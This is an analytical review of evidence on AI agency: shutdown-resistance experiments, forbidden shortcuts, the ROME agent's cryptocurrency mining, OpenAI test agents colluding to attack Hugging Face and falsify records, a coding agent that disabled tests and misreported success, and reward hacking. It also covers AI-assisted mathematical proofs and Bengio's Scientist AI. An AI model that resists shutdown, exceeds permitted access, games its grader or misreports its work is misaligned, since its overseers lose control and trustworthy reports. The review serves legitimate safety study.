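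Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about fake messages. When Claude Fable 5 couldn't check whether a request to stop was genuine, it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones, but it ignored all but one of the fake ones. When it had a signature to check, it always stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but almost anyone who could edit a file could have stopped it.

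Models sometimes resisted shutdown even after confirming that the request was authentic. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures to comply, or a little under 1% of all trials, came after the signature had passed the check. The reasons the models gave were often that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown, citing a repair it had completed but not yet submitted. These reasons may not be the real causes, but they are more consistent with a drive to finish the task than with a wish to survive.

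Biyani and colleagues tested only how a model responds after it receives a request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The goals came from the prompts, and all the tasks were software work, so we don't know whether scientific tasks would give similar results.

### When the permitted route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied a wider range of instrumental behaviour. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks in a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget, using an account with higher privileges, or disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took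 the shortcut.

That total includes some harmless cases, because two of the eight versions of each task allowed the shortcut. The differences the researchers published imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from those two versions.

When the rules forbade the shortcut but the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 attempts. When the official procedure couldn't succeed, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut but it no longer helped with the task, models almost never used it.

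In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team to keep its service from slowing down and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortage and left the task unfinished. When the models gathered resources or bypassed controls, they mostly did so because the current task required it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent long-term planning against users.

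### The comparison with and without science training

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes self-preservation by AI agents to goal-directed activity combined with tools and situational awareness. Reinforcement learning on maths and code could contribute by making a model more persistent, but none of the shutdown experiments tests this. Palisade gave models maths problems to solve during its experiment but did not train them on maths. All the experiments used finished models from different companies, which differed in both their earlier training and their safety training. To find the effect of science training, researchers would need to compare two copies of one model that differ only in that training.

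In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train copies of four assistant models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on either mathematics or code. They then used only written questions to measure 15 aspects of the models' behavior, including preferences for power and survival and willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

Reinforcement learning changed the models' scores by an average of 1.53 percentage points across all the measures, compared with 4.96 for copies that had supervised fine-tuning on the same subjects. Only 3 of the 60 combinations of model and measure changed clearly after reinforcement learning. All three were in the 8-billion-weight Llama model, and they concerned harmful requests, stereotypes and made-up facts. Preferences for power or survival showed no clear change. Reinforcement learning also left the distance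 between the models' internal activity on power-seeking and neutral answers largely intact.

This is the most direct evidence here about narrow training, and it suggests little change in either direction. It doesn't reproduce the large fall in Olmo, perhaps because of Olmo's training on instructions and conversation, the longer run or the different test. But the results combine the maths and code copies, so opposite changes could partly cancel out. The models were also small and only answered questions about their preferences. A stronger test would give a maths-trained copy and its original the same long tasks in a terminal, with a shutdown script that either model could disable.

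## Unplanned behaviour in real systems, and behaviour in ordinary use

Researchers designed all of these tests of power-seeking and shutdown, so a sceptic can say that the models only responded to the set-up. An unplanned incident, such as an agent taking computing power that nobody offered it, shows that this behaviour can happen outside an experiment. But we can't tell from incidents how often it happens, because we hear about the striking cases and not the uneventful ones. We also can't tell which part of the training was responsible, because we have no copy of the agent trained without that part to compare it with.

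### A coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an open coding agent, on a Qwen3 model. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes its training, which used over a million recorded attempts at tasks. The team further pretrained the model on software work, then fine-tuned it in two supervised rounds, and finally trained it with reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools.

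The team learned of the problem from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than from its own training measurements. Early one morning, the firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs, and they consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found from the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

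In one case, the agent opened an unauthorised connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside computer. It also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. According to the team, neither action was prompted or needed for the tasks. The team calls them "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning.

The phrase is hard to interpret because an instrumental action is a means to an end and a side effect is not. Mining cryptocurrency would be instrumental in the sense that worries safety researchers if the agent did it because money would help with its task, but not if the agent happened to start a miner while trying many commands.

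The team's account of the incident doesn't settle which of these happened, because it includes none of the agent's reasoning, no full logs, and no evidence that the mining served any goal. The team analysed its logs statistically, but it describes only three broad categories of problem (safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness) and gives no rates. Mining could have occurred in 1 attempt in 100,000, for example, or in 1 in 100.

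The incident drew wide attention only in March 2026, when the press reported it more dramatically. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) presents it as an escape. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects it with warnings about "convergent instrumental goals". An online forum post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, states that the agent had concluded that money would help it complete its task. Commenters objected that the paper gives no such motive.

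### Other explanations for the mining

People discussing the post suggest other explanations, including that an outsider might have planted instructions for the agent to find, or that an employee might have used the model to mine. The post's author doubts that competent researchers could have missed either in the logs, but another commenter can easily imagine them doing so. Neither cites evidence beyond the paper.

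The agent that did the mining may also have been a model other than ROME. The team describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, and it produced much of that data by having various language models attempt tasks. However, the team writes that the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning and that it compared the firewall's alerts with records from that stage. This explanation can therefore be right only if the team described the incident carelessly. If it is right, we can learn little from the incident about the effects of ROME's training.

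The most harmless explanation comes from a follow-up statement that a commenter on the post quotes and attributes to Alibaba. According to the statement, a model had to investigate unusually high processor use on a server as part of a security audit, and it simulated a miner to create a suspicious process. If so, the mining was a misguided way of doing the task rather than an attempt to gain resources.

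According to the statement, everything happened inside an isolated test environment and affected nothing outside it. This doesn't fit well with the paper, which describes a connection to an outside address, higher running costs and repeated violations over several runs. The statement may cover only one of several episodes. ROME is fairly good evidence that agents in training can take harmful actions that nobody requested, but weak evidence that they seek resources.

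### Twelve hundred agents and one message board

We know much more about the second incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI later gave three outside researchers about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

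The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

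Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages for one another. One of them started the main message board with a request for ideas. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a model would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't exploited the intended flaw. They spent days trying to fool this imagined check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

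Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
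| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model classified about 60 agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Two-thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or login details. This is instrumental behaviour, but its aim seems to have been to raise the score, not to survive. Many agents took part in experiments that risked ending their own runs, to learn something that might help the others. Some agents recruited others and pressured those with little time left. One agent that still had a very large budget was persuaded by others to end its run early. That agent reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" because it had already seen the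 flag and expected the scorer to notice.

These sacrifices don't fit the simplest account of reward-seeking, in which each agent acts only to raise its own score. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions.

### Agents that held back

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

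A few agents did limit their own actions. One judged the attack malicious and did not take part. Another kept using login details it shouldn't have had, but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person.

No agent alerted a human. The investigators found between three and six that considered it, and these gave reasons for not doing so, such as that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. In about 7% of the records, an agent ran a small test of falsifying the record itself and succeeded. In their written reasoning about this, the agents discussed the automatic scorer and rarely mentioned avoiding detection by people.

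If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, these numbers imply that at most about 6% of them used the board, but nearly all the agents on it when the attack started joined in. The 6% figure could be too low as an overall rate of cheating, since other agents may have cheated alone.

The investigators could not establish where the behaviour came from. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how it arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They couldn't test the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI removed some details about its training from the report. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If attempts that used the boards scored well, training would have strengthened the habit, but outsiders can't check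 the scores.

A weakness of the analysis is that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because the records were too long for three people to read in six days. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. We also don't know whether the agents would have succeeded in cheating, because many of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for unknown reasons.

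### The same model at work

Many people use GPT-5.6 Sol every day without seeing anything like this. In 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that any explanation of the attack also has to explain their experience. The writer uses the model for programming and long discussions of software design, and reports that it doesn't cheat. A more common problem is that it follows written instructions too literally. Yet the model had cheated so much on METR's test of long tasks that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score. Someone who knew only that result would expect the model to hunt for a hidden answer key in every request, which would make it nearly useless. The developers' fast-growing revenue suggests that many other people do find the models useful.

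To explain the contrast, nostalgebraist distinguishes two things that reinforcement learning can produce in a model. One is a reflex, a habit that earned reward in training and that the model repeats whether or not it still helps. The other is flexible pursuit of reward, in which the model works out what will score well in the present situation and does it. We can tell them apart by giving the model new evidence and seeing whether its behaviour adapts.

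Claude Fable 5's writing style is an example of a reflex. The model keeps using certain mannerisms even after a user convinces it that they are annoying and it can explain accurately why they fail with that user. A model pursuing the user's approval would stop using them. The ExploitGym agents, by contrast, tried another approach when one failed, and they organised days of work around a guess about the scorer.

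Nostalgebraist thinks nearly all the bad habits that people see from models in everyday work, including overstating success, are reflexes. On this view, models pursue goals flexibly mainly when a task looks graded, like an exam or a benchmark with a clear measure of success. Similarly, a student may learn to pick the longest option in a teacher's multiple-choice tests because it is usually correct, but years later the same person doesn't search for a secret marking scheme at work.

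Some anecdotal evidence supports this more directly. When nostalgebraist gave Claude models a numerical score to raise, they exploited its flaws and neglected what it was meant to measure. The results were much better when the prompt used the scoring criteria to describe what was wanted, without a score. The task was the same, but only the scored version looked like a test. These trials were informal, and nostalgebraist only hypothesizes that the appearance of grading affected the models' behaviour.

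The distinction may also be less sharp than it seems. One commenter points out that more varied training could produce more sophisticated reflexes that respond to more features of a situation. A large enough set of these reflexes might be hard to tell from flexible pursuit of a goal.

### Schoen's reply

Schoen, co-author of the study of metagaming in o3, thinks that this argument relies too much on one person's experience. Schoen expects most researchers to agree that models game their tasks fairly regularly in everyday coding, and cites Greenblatt, who has described current models as "pretty misaligned" after using them heavily. Schoen's other main evidence is the experiment in which planted beliefs about the grader changed how often o3 broke its promises, which wouldn't have happened if the behaviour were a fixed habit. Schoen also isn't surprised that models often behave well, since nobody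 claims that they cheat all the time.

The two agree on a good deal. nostalgebraist accepted the o3 result and saw other users' reports of more misconduct as consistent with the proposal that behaviour depends on the setting. Schoen does not claim that o3 had become malicious, since tests found no emergent misalignment. But Schoen considers this proposal much weaker than the original argument and wants predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

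The o3 experiment gives some support to both. It is clear evidence of flexible pursuit, but the grader's influence didn't clearly grow on the more realistic programming exercises. We would roughly expect this if pursuit depends on how much a task resembles a test, although a single training run can't establish that it does.

They also disagree about why the models are good at software design, which has no answer key. In nostalgebraist's view, skill from graded tasks carries over to ordinary work without the ruthless pursuit of a score. Schoen suspects that companies reward software design directly, using language models to write the criteria and grade the results. If so, the models' skill at software design isn't evidence that skill transfers from checkable tasks without that behaviour.

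Another participant in the discussion suggests that a model might pursue reward in both settings. It can exploit a simple grader by guessing what scores well, but it can't do this with a complex grader and a realistic request, so its best strategy there is to do what the user seems to want. The good behaviour in ordinary use would then come from the same motive as the cheating, and might not last if the model became better at guessing the grading criteria. Researchers could test this by giving the model specific beliefs about the grader and then observing it in ordinary conversations that don't look like tests.

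### Graded, unattended or impossible

Models may misbehave on graded tasks because these tend to be long, with nobody checking on the model's progress, rather than because they look like tests. Greenblatt often has agents work alone on very difficult tasks, and has found that cheating seems to become more likely as they put more work into a task. Another user describes telling a coding agent to continue until several hundred tests passed. Hours later it reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and written the expected answers into the program for 10 others. The same user sees little misconduct in closely supervised sessions.

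Cheating may also be a last resort. On ExploitGym, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Similarly, the models in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office-style tasks took forbidden shortcuts mostly when the official procedure couldn't succeed. Most everyday requests can be completed, so a model would have less reason to cheat on them even if it pursued success in the same way everywhere.

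The ExploitGym agents were taking an obvious test, many of them for days, with no human in the conversation and often with no honest way to pass. The incident alone doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed, but researchers could vary them one at a time by giving a model the same task with and without a visible score, with and without regular check-ins, and in solvable and unsolvable versions.

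The evidence so far suggests that models show broad agency in certain situations rather than in everything they do. The OpenAI agents showed all four parts of agency at once. They made plans lasting days, reasoned about their own evaluation, pursued a passing score by almost any route, and gathered access and infrastructure along the way. They used a very wide range of methods, but nearly everything they did served to help them or other agents pass one test, and the records contain no sign of a goal beyond that. GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary work would look very different if it pursued scores this way all the time.

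Neither incident shows that training on science alone would have this effect. ROME was trained mostly on software and tool use, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its research model. But situations that seem to bring out such behaviour are easy to create by accident. For example, a chemist might ask an agent to run all weekend until it finds a molecule that scores above some threshold. The agent would then have a score to raise, no supervision, and a task that may be impossible.

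## Which systems have made scientific discoveries: specialised programs and general agents

A chemist who doesn't want to leave an agent unsupervised could use a specialised program such as ether0, which only proposes molecules. We can judge what science would lose by relying on such programs by comparing their achievements with those of general models. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two kinds of system have been applied to different problems, with different budgets and developers.

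### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind described in 2021, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. It first collects similar sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably lie close to each other in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. A neural network uses this evidence to estimate how each pair of positions is related and to place the amino acids in space. The network repeats this process several times, starting each time from its previous answer.

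DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein shapes that laboratories had already measured, adjusting the network's weights to reduce its prediction error. The training involved no rewards for the results of actions. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold's median error for protein backbones was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

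AlphaFold also produces a confidence score for each part of a prediction, which is almost the only information it has about itself. Its inputs cannot represent a user, a test or an off switch. In this case, superhuman scientific work needed no agency. But the developers had about 170,000 measured structures to train on and a question that takes the same form for every protein, and few open problems in science offer either advantage.

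### Reinforcement learning on formal proofs

DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, is a closer test of outcome-based training. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. At each point, AlphaProof has a list of statements left to prove and chooses one proof step, such as starting an induction. A network generates possible steps and estimates how many more the proof will need, while a search explores the most promising sequences, much as a chess program does with moves. AlphaProof loses one point for each step, so shorter proofs score higher.

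DeepMind first trained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematical text, then had it imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. For the reinforcement learning, another language model translated about a million maths problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. When a problem is especially hard, AlphaProof can generate many variations on it and train on those before trying again.

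At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion program for geometry solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which took up to three days on a problem, far longer than contestants get.

AlphaProof plans ahead, but it can only add steps to a proof, and no proof step can edit a file or delay a shutdown. Its input doesn't show whether a problem comes from a competition or from practice. It can still exploit mistakes in its tasks. If a faulty translation makes a statement trivially true, the trivial proof earns full reward, and AlphaProof cannot represent that this was unintended. So a system can plan and exploit a faulty task without any situational awareness. AlphaProof's Olympiad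 results show great skill rather than discovery, because the problems already had known solutions.

### A general model inside a fixed loop

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind released in 2025, is a hybrid. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any new version. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs found so far.
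2. It shows them, with their scores, to a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, and asks for a change.
3. It runs and scores the changed program.
4. It saves the result for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve improves only its collection of programs, while Gemini's weights stay fixed. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications, and applying it recursively to 4-by-4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems and reports that it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

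Gemini, the model inside AlphaEvolve, was trained on text about AI companies and tests, unlike AlphaFold. But each request to it contains only some instructions, programs and scores, and its reply can change only the marked code. The system keeps working on a problem because ordinary software sends these requests in a loop, which the operator can stop. These limits don't prevent reward hacking. Terence Tao and other mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025 reported that it was very good at finding flaws in their scoring programs.

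AlphaEvolve also needs a score that can improve gradually. It can find a faster way to multiply matrices, but it can't prove that no faster way exists. General models have now produced such a proof. The time needed to multiply large n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n raised to some power. AlphaEvolve's method would give a power of about 2.79, and human researchers had reached about 2.37 by other means. In November 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the best possible power is 9/4, or 2.25. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that proving that the power must be above 2 had seemed not much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

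### Three proofs by general models

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, has had the most attention. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had worked on with the company's model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. Alpöge chose the problem and set the direction. He describes trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guiding the work to a setting where they might work again. Claude then took over more of the mathematics and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude worked out the length of the long chain of transformations, called theta lifts, that the proof needed. The timeline in the announcement covers about six weeks.

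Claude had also failed at the same problem earlier, when Anthropic asked it to try, but it produced a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. According to Anthropic, Claude volunteered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This took more initiative than the request required, although it still served the request's purpose.

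The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, so people could check it by computer without trusting Claude or following its argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checking programs accepted the proof. The volunteers ran these programs on a plain export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further checks that found no errors, including one by an independently written program that went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

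OpenAI's agents had far less human help during the work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents finished about 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

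People chose the problem here too. OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, had been solved. We can't be sure how much of the central method the agents found for themselves, because its source is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, alleges that OpenAI adopted their approach after hearing of their progress. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, but also that the company's solution to the full problem used a similar method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it says this is unlikely.

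The third proof concerns polynomials whose value stays between 0 and 1 when every variable is 0 or 1. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if the value of such a polynomial varies enough, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it, however many variables there are. Influence means the change from switching a variable, squared and averaged over all inputs. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

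f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Switching x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switching x₃ changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Switching x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only in the half of cases where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer.

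Physical Superintelligence, a startup, ran an unreleased Anthropic model inside its own research system. On the third day of the run, the system completed a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that Lean accepted. The company then gave it related problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he doesn't know how much the research system contributed and how much the model did. Unlike with the Riemann proof, human readers soon understood this one, and four of them have written an exposition.

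| System | Training | Permitted actions | Who set the goal | Who or what checked the result | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Prediction of measured shapes | Output a shape | Its developers | Laboratory measurements | One kind of question |
| AlphaProof | Code and maths text, human proofs, then rewards for proofs | Add steps to a proof | People who supplied the problems | Lean | Mathematical statements in Lean |
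| AlphaEvolve | A general model with no further training | Change marked parts of a program | The user, through a scoring program | The scoring program | Problems with an automatic score |
| Claude with Alpöge | Text, then an unpublished mix | Discuss ideas and write proofs | Alpöge | Lean and outside mathematicians | General |
| OpenAI's agents | Text, then an unpublished mix | Exchange messages and write proofs | OpenAI | Lean | General |
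| Physical Superintelligence's system | An Anthropic model with unpublished training | Search for proofs inside the company's system | The company | Lean and outside mathematicians | A general model in a system built for research |

### Whether the work needed general agents

The general models solved much harder problems than any specialised program had. That is some evidence for generality, but the companies had also put far more money into general models, which they can sell to almost anyone. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems in the September effort. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, although the agents used a different model whose costs are unknown. The 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same price,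 excluding the cost of training the model. AlphaProof's network has about 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Nobody seems to have given a specialised prover a comparable budget and tried it on the Riemann hypothesis, so we don't know how far one would get.

Formal checking also reduced the need for a trustworthy agent. A mathematician can't read 17 million lines and would be unwise to accept them just because a language model produced them. The proof is still usable because Lean, a specialised program with no goals, can check it. The same method could work with a prover much narrower than Claude.

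Still, broad knowledge probably helped a lot. Alpöge's proof draws on many parts of number theory, including some that Alpöge had not mastered. Guy Blanc and others who studied the Aaronson–Ambainis proof write that it "draws on and extends several lines of work" in two fields. A general model can read that literature, find methods from one area that might apply in another, discuss the idea with a mathematician in ordinary language, and then write the definitions that a formal proof needs. AlphaProof, by contrast, starts only after someone has stated the problem in Lean.

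But a model can have wide knowledge without having wide-ranging goals. Minsky imagined a machine that turned the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The actual proof came from a model that worked with a mathematician for about six weeks on a problem the mathematician had chosen. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a model needed a goal beyond its assignment to find any of the three proofs. However, the accounts are weak evidence that the models had no such goals, because they focus on the mathematics and come mostly from people with a stake in the result.

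The Navier–Stokes run also used abilities that can be dangerous elsewhere. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, they divided up a hard task, shared partial results and kept going for days, but they had permission to communicate and a problem they could solve honestly. If the proof depended on teamwork at this scale, it would be hard to remove the risk while keeping the ability. We can't tell from one run whether it did, and the Riemann and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs don't seem to have needed thousands of agents.

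### Research without an answer key

All three proofs answered questions that mathematicians had stated precisely years earlier and already regarded as important. Much research starts without such a question, and the scientist has to decide what is worth studying, whether a surprising result is real, and which findings to report.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard for an employee on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's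 index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

METR, the evaluation group, found a similar pattern. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some kinds of task. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

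Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Outcome-based training would help explain it, since a program can reward a correct proof but not a good choice of question. The gap appears even within the mathematical results. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Lean had accepted this proof, but that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the paper unreadable without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is well explained. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by late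 November and still relied on thirteen steps it didn't prove.

This weakens one argument for general agents in science, which is that, unlike specialised programs, they can handle the whole of research, including the parts nobody can specify in advance. So far, general agents are strongest where a program can check the answer, which is also where specialised systems have the best chance of competing. The mathematicians and companies behind the three proofs decided what to work on.

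The division may not last. Arvind Narayanan reports that agents doing open-ended research showed limits in creativity and judgement, but accepts that developers might overcome these limits soon. He expects people to keep a role in the parts of research that are hard to write down as tasks, and thinks this is useful for keeping control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws a more alarming conclusion from the Riemann proof. He thinks the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself.

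To close the gap in scientific judgement with reinforcement learning, developers would have to reward research that has no answer key, using a grader that is much easier to fool than the proof checker Lean. This training may therefore also increase the reward a model can get by studying its grader.

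## Designs for scientific AI that does not pursue goals

If graders for open-ended research are easy to fool, developers might avoid rewarding a system for research results. Several researchers have proposed designs that use AI to supply knowledge or do limited jobs and leave long-term goals to people.

### Tools and agents

The dispute about such designs goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps works out a good route and lets the driver decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would also drive the car. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, and that this would avoid much of the danger that worried the institute.

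Yudkowsky replied that nobody can judge a complicated plan just by looking at it, the way a driver can judge a route. A system that searches for the plan most likely to work may find one with disastrous side effects. It would also need a good model of what people care about to choose which of a plan's many consequences to mention.

Karnofsky described a way of using an AI without saying how to build one. The most detailed design since then comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

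### How Scientist AI would answer a question

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which has two parts. The world model generates causal theories that could explain a body of data. The inference machine uses those theories to give probabilities for answers to questions.

The world model weights each theory by its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if the theory is true. The prior halves with every extra bit in the theory's description, so simpler theories start with more weight. Suppose two theories explain why some molecules damage the liver. Theory A takes 10 bits to write down and theory B takes 13, so A starts with 2³ = 8 times the weight of B. If the data are twice as probable under B, the final weights are 8 to 2, or 80% for A and 20% for B.

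A chemist then asks whether a new molecule will damage the liver. Theory A puts the risk at 5% and theory B at 60%. The inference machine averages them:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%

A system that used only the best theory would estimate the risk at 5%. If the laboratory rejects every molecule with a risk above 10%, the two systems lead to opposite decisions.

No computer can list every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate these calculations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the methods only on short theories in particular fields, and with networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

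A language model learns to continue a text as its author would, and it can pick up the author's goals in the process. Scientist AI would instead treat "someone wrote X" as a fact to explain. One possible explanation is that X is true, and another is that the author wanted to mislead people. By considering such explanations, the system could learn about deception without deceiving anyone itself.

### Which parts of agency the design restricts

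Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns only to estimate probabilities accurately has no such preference, but it acquires one if one kind of answer counts double in its training.

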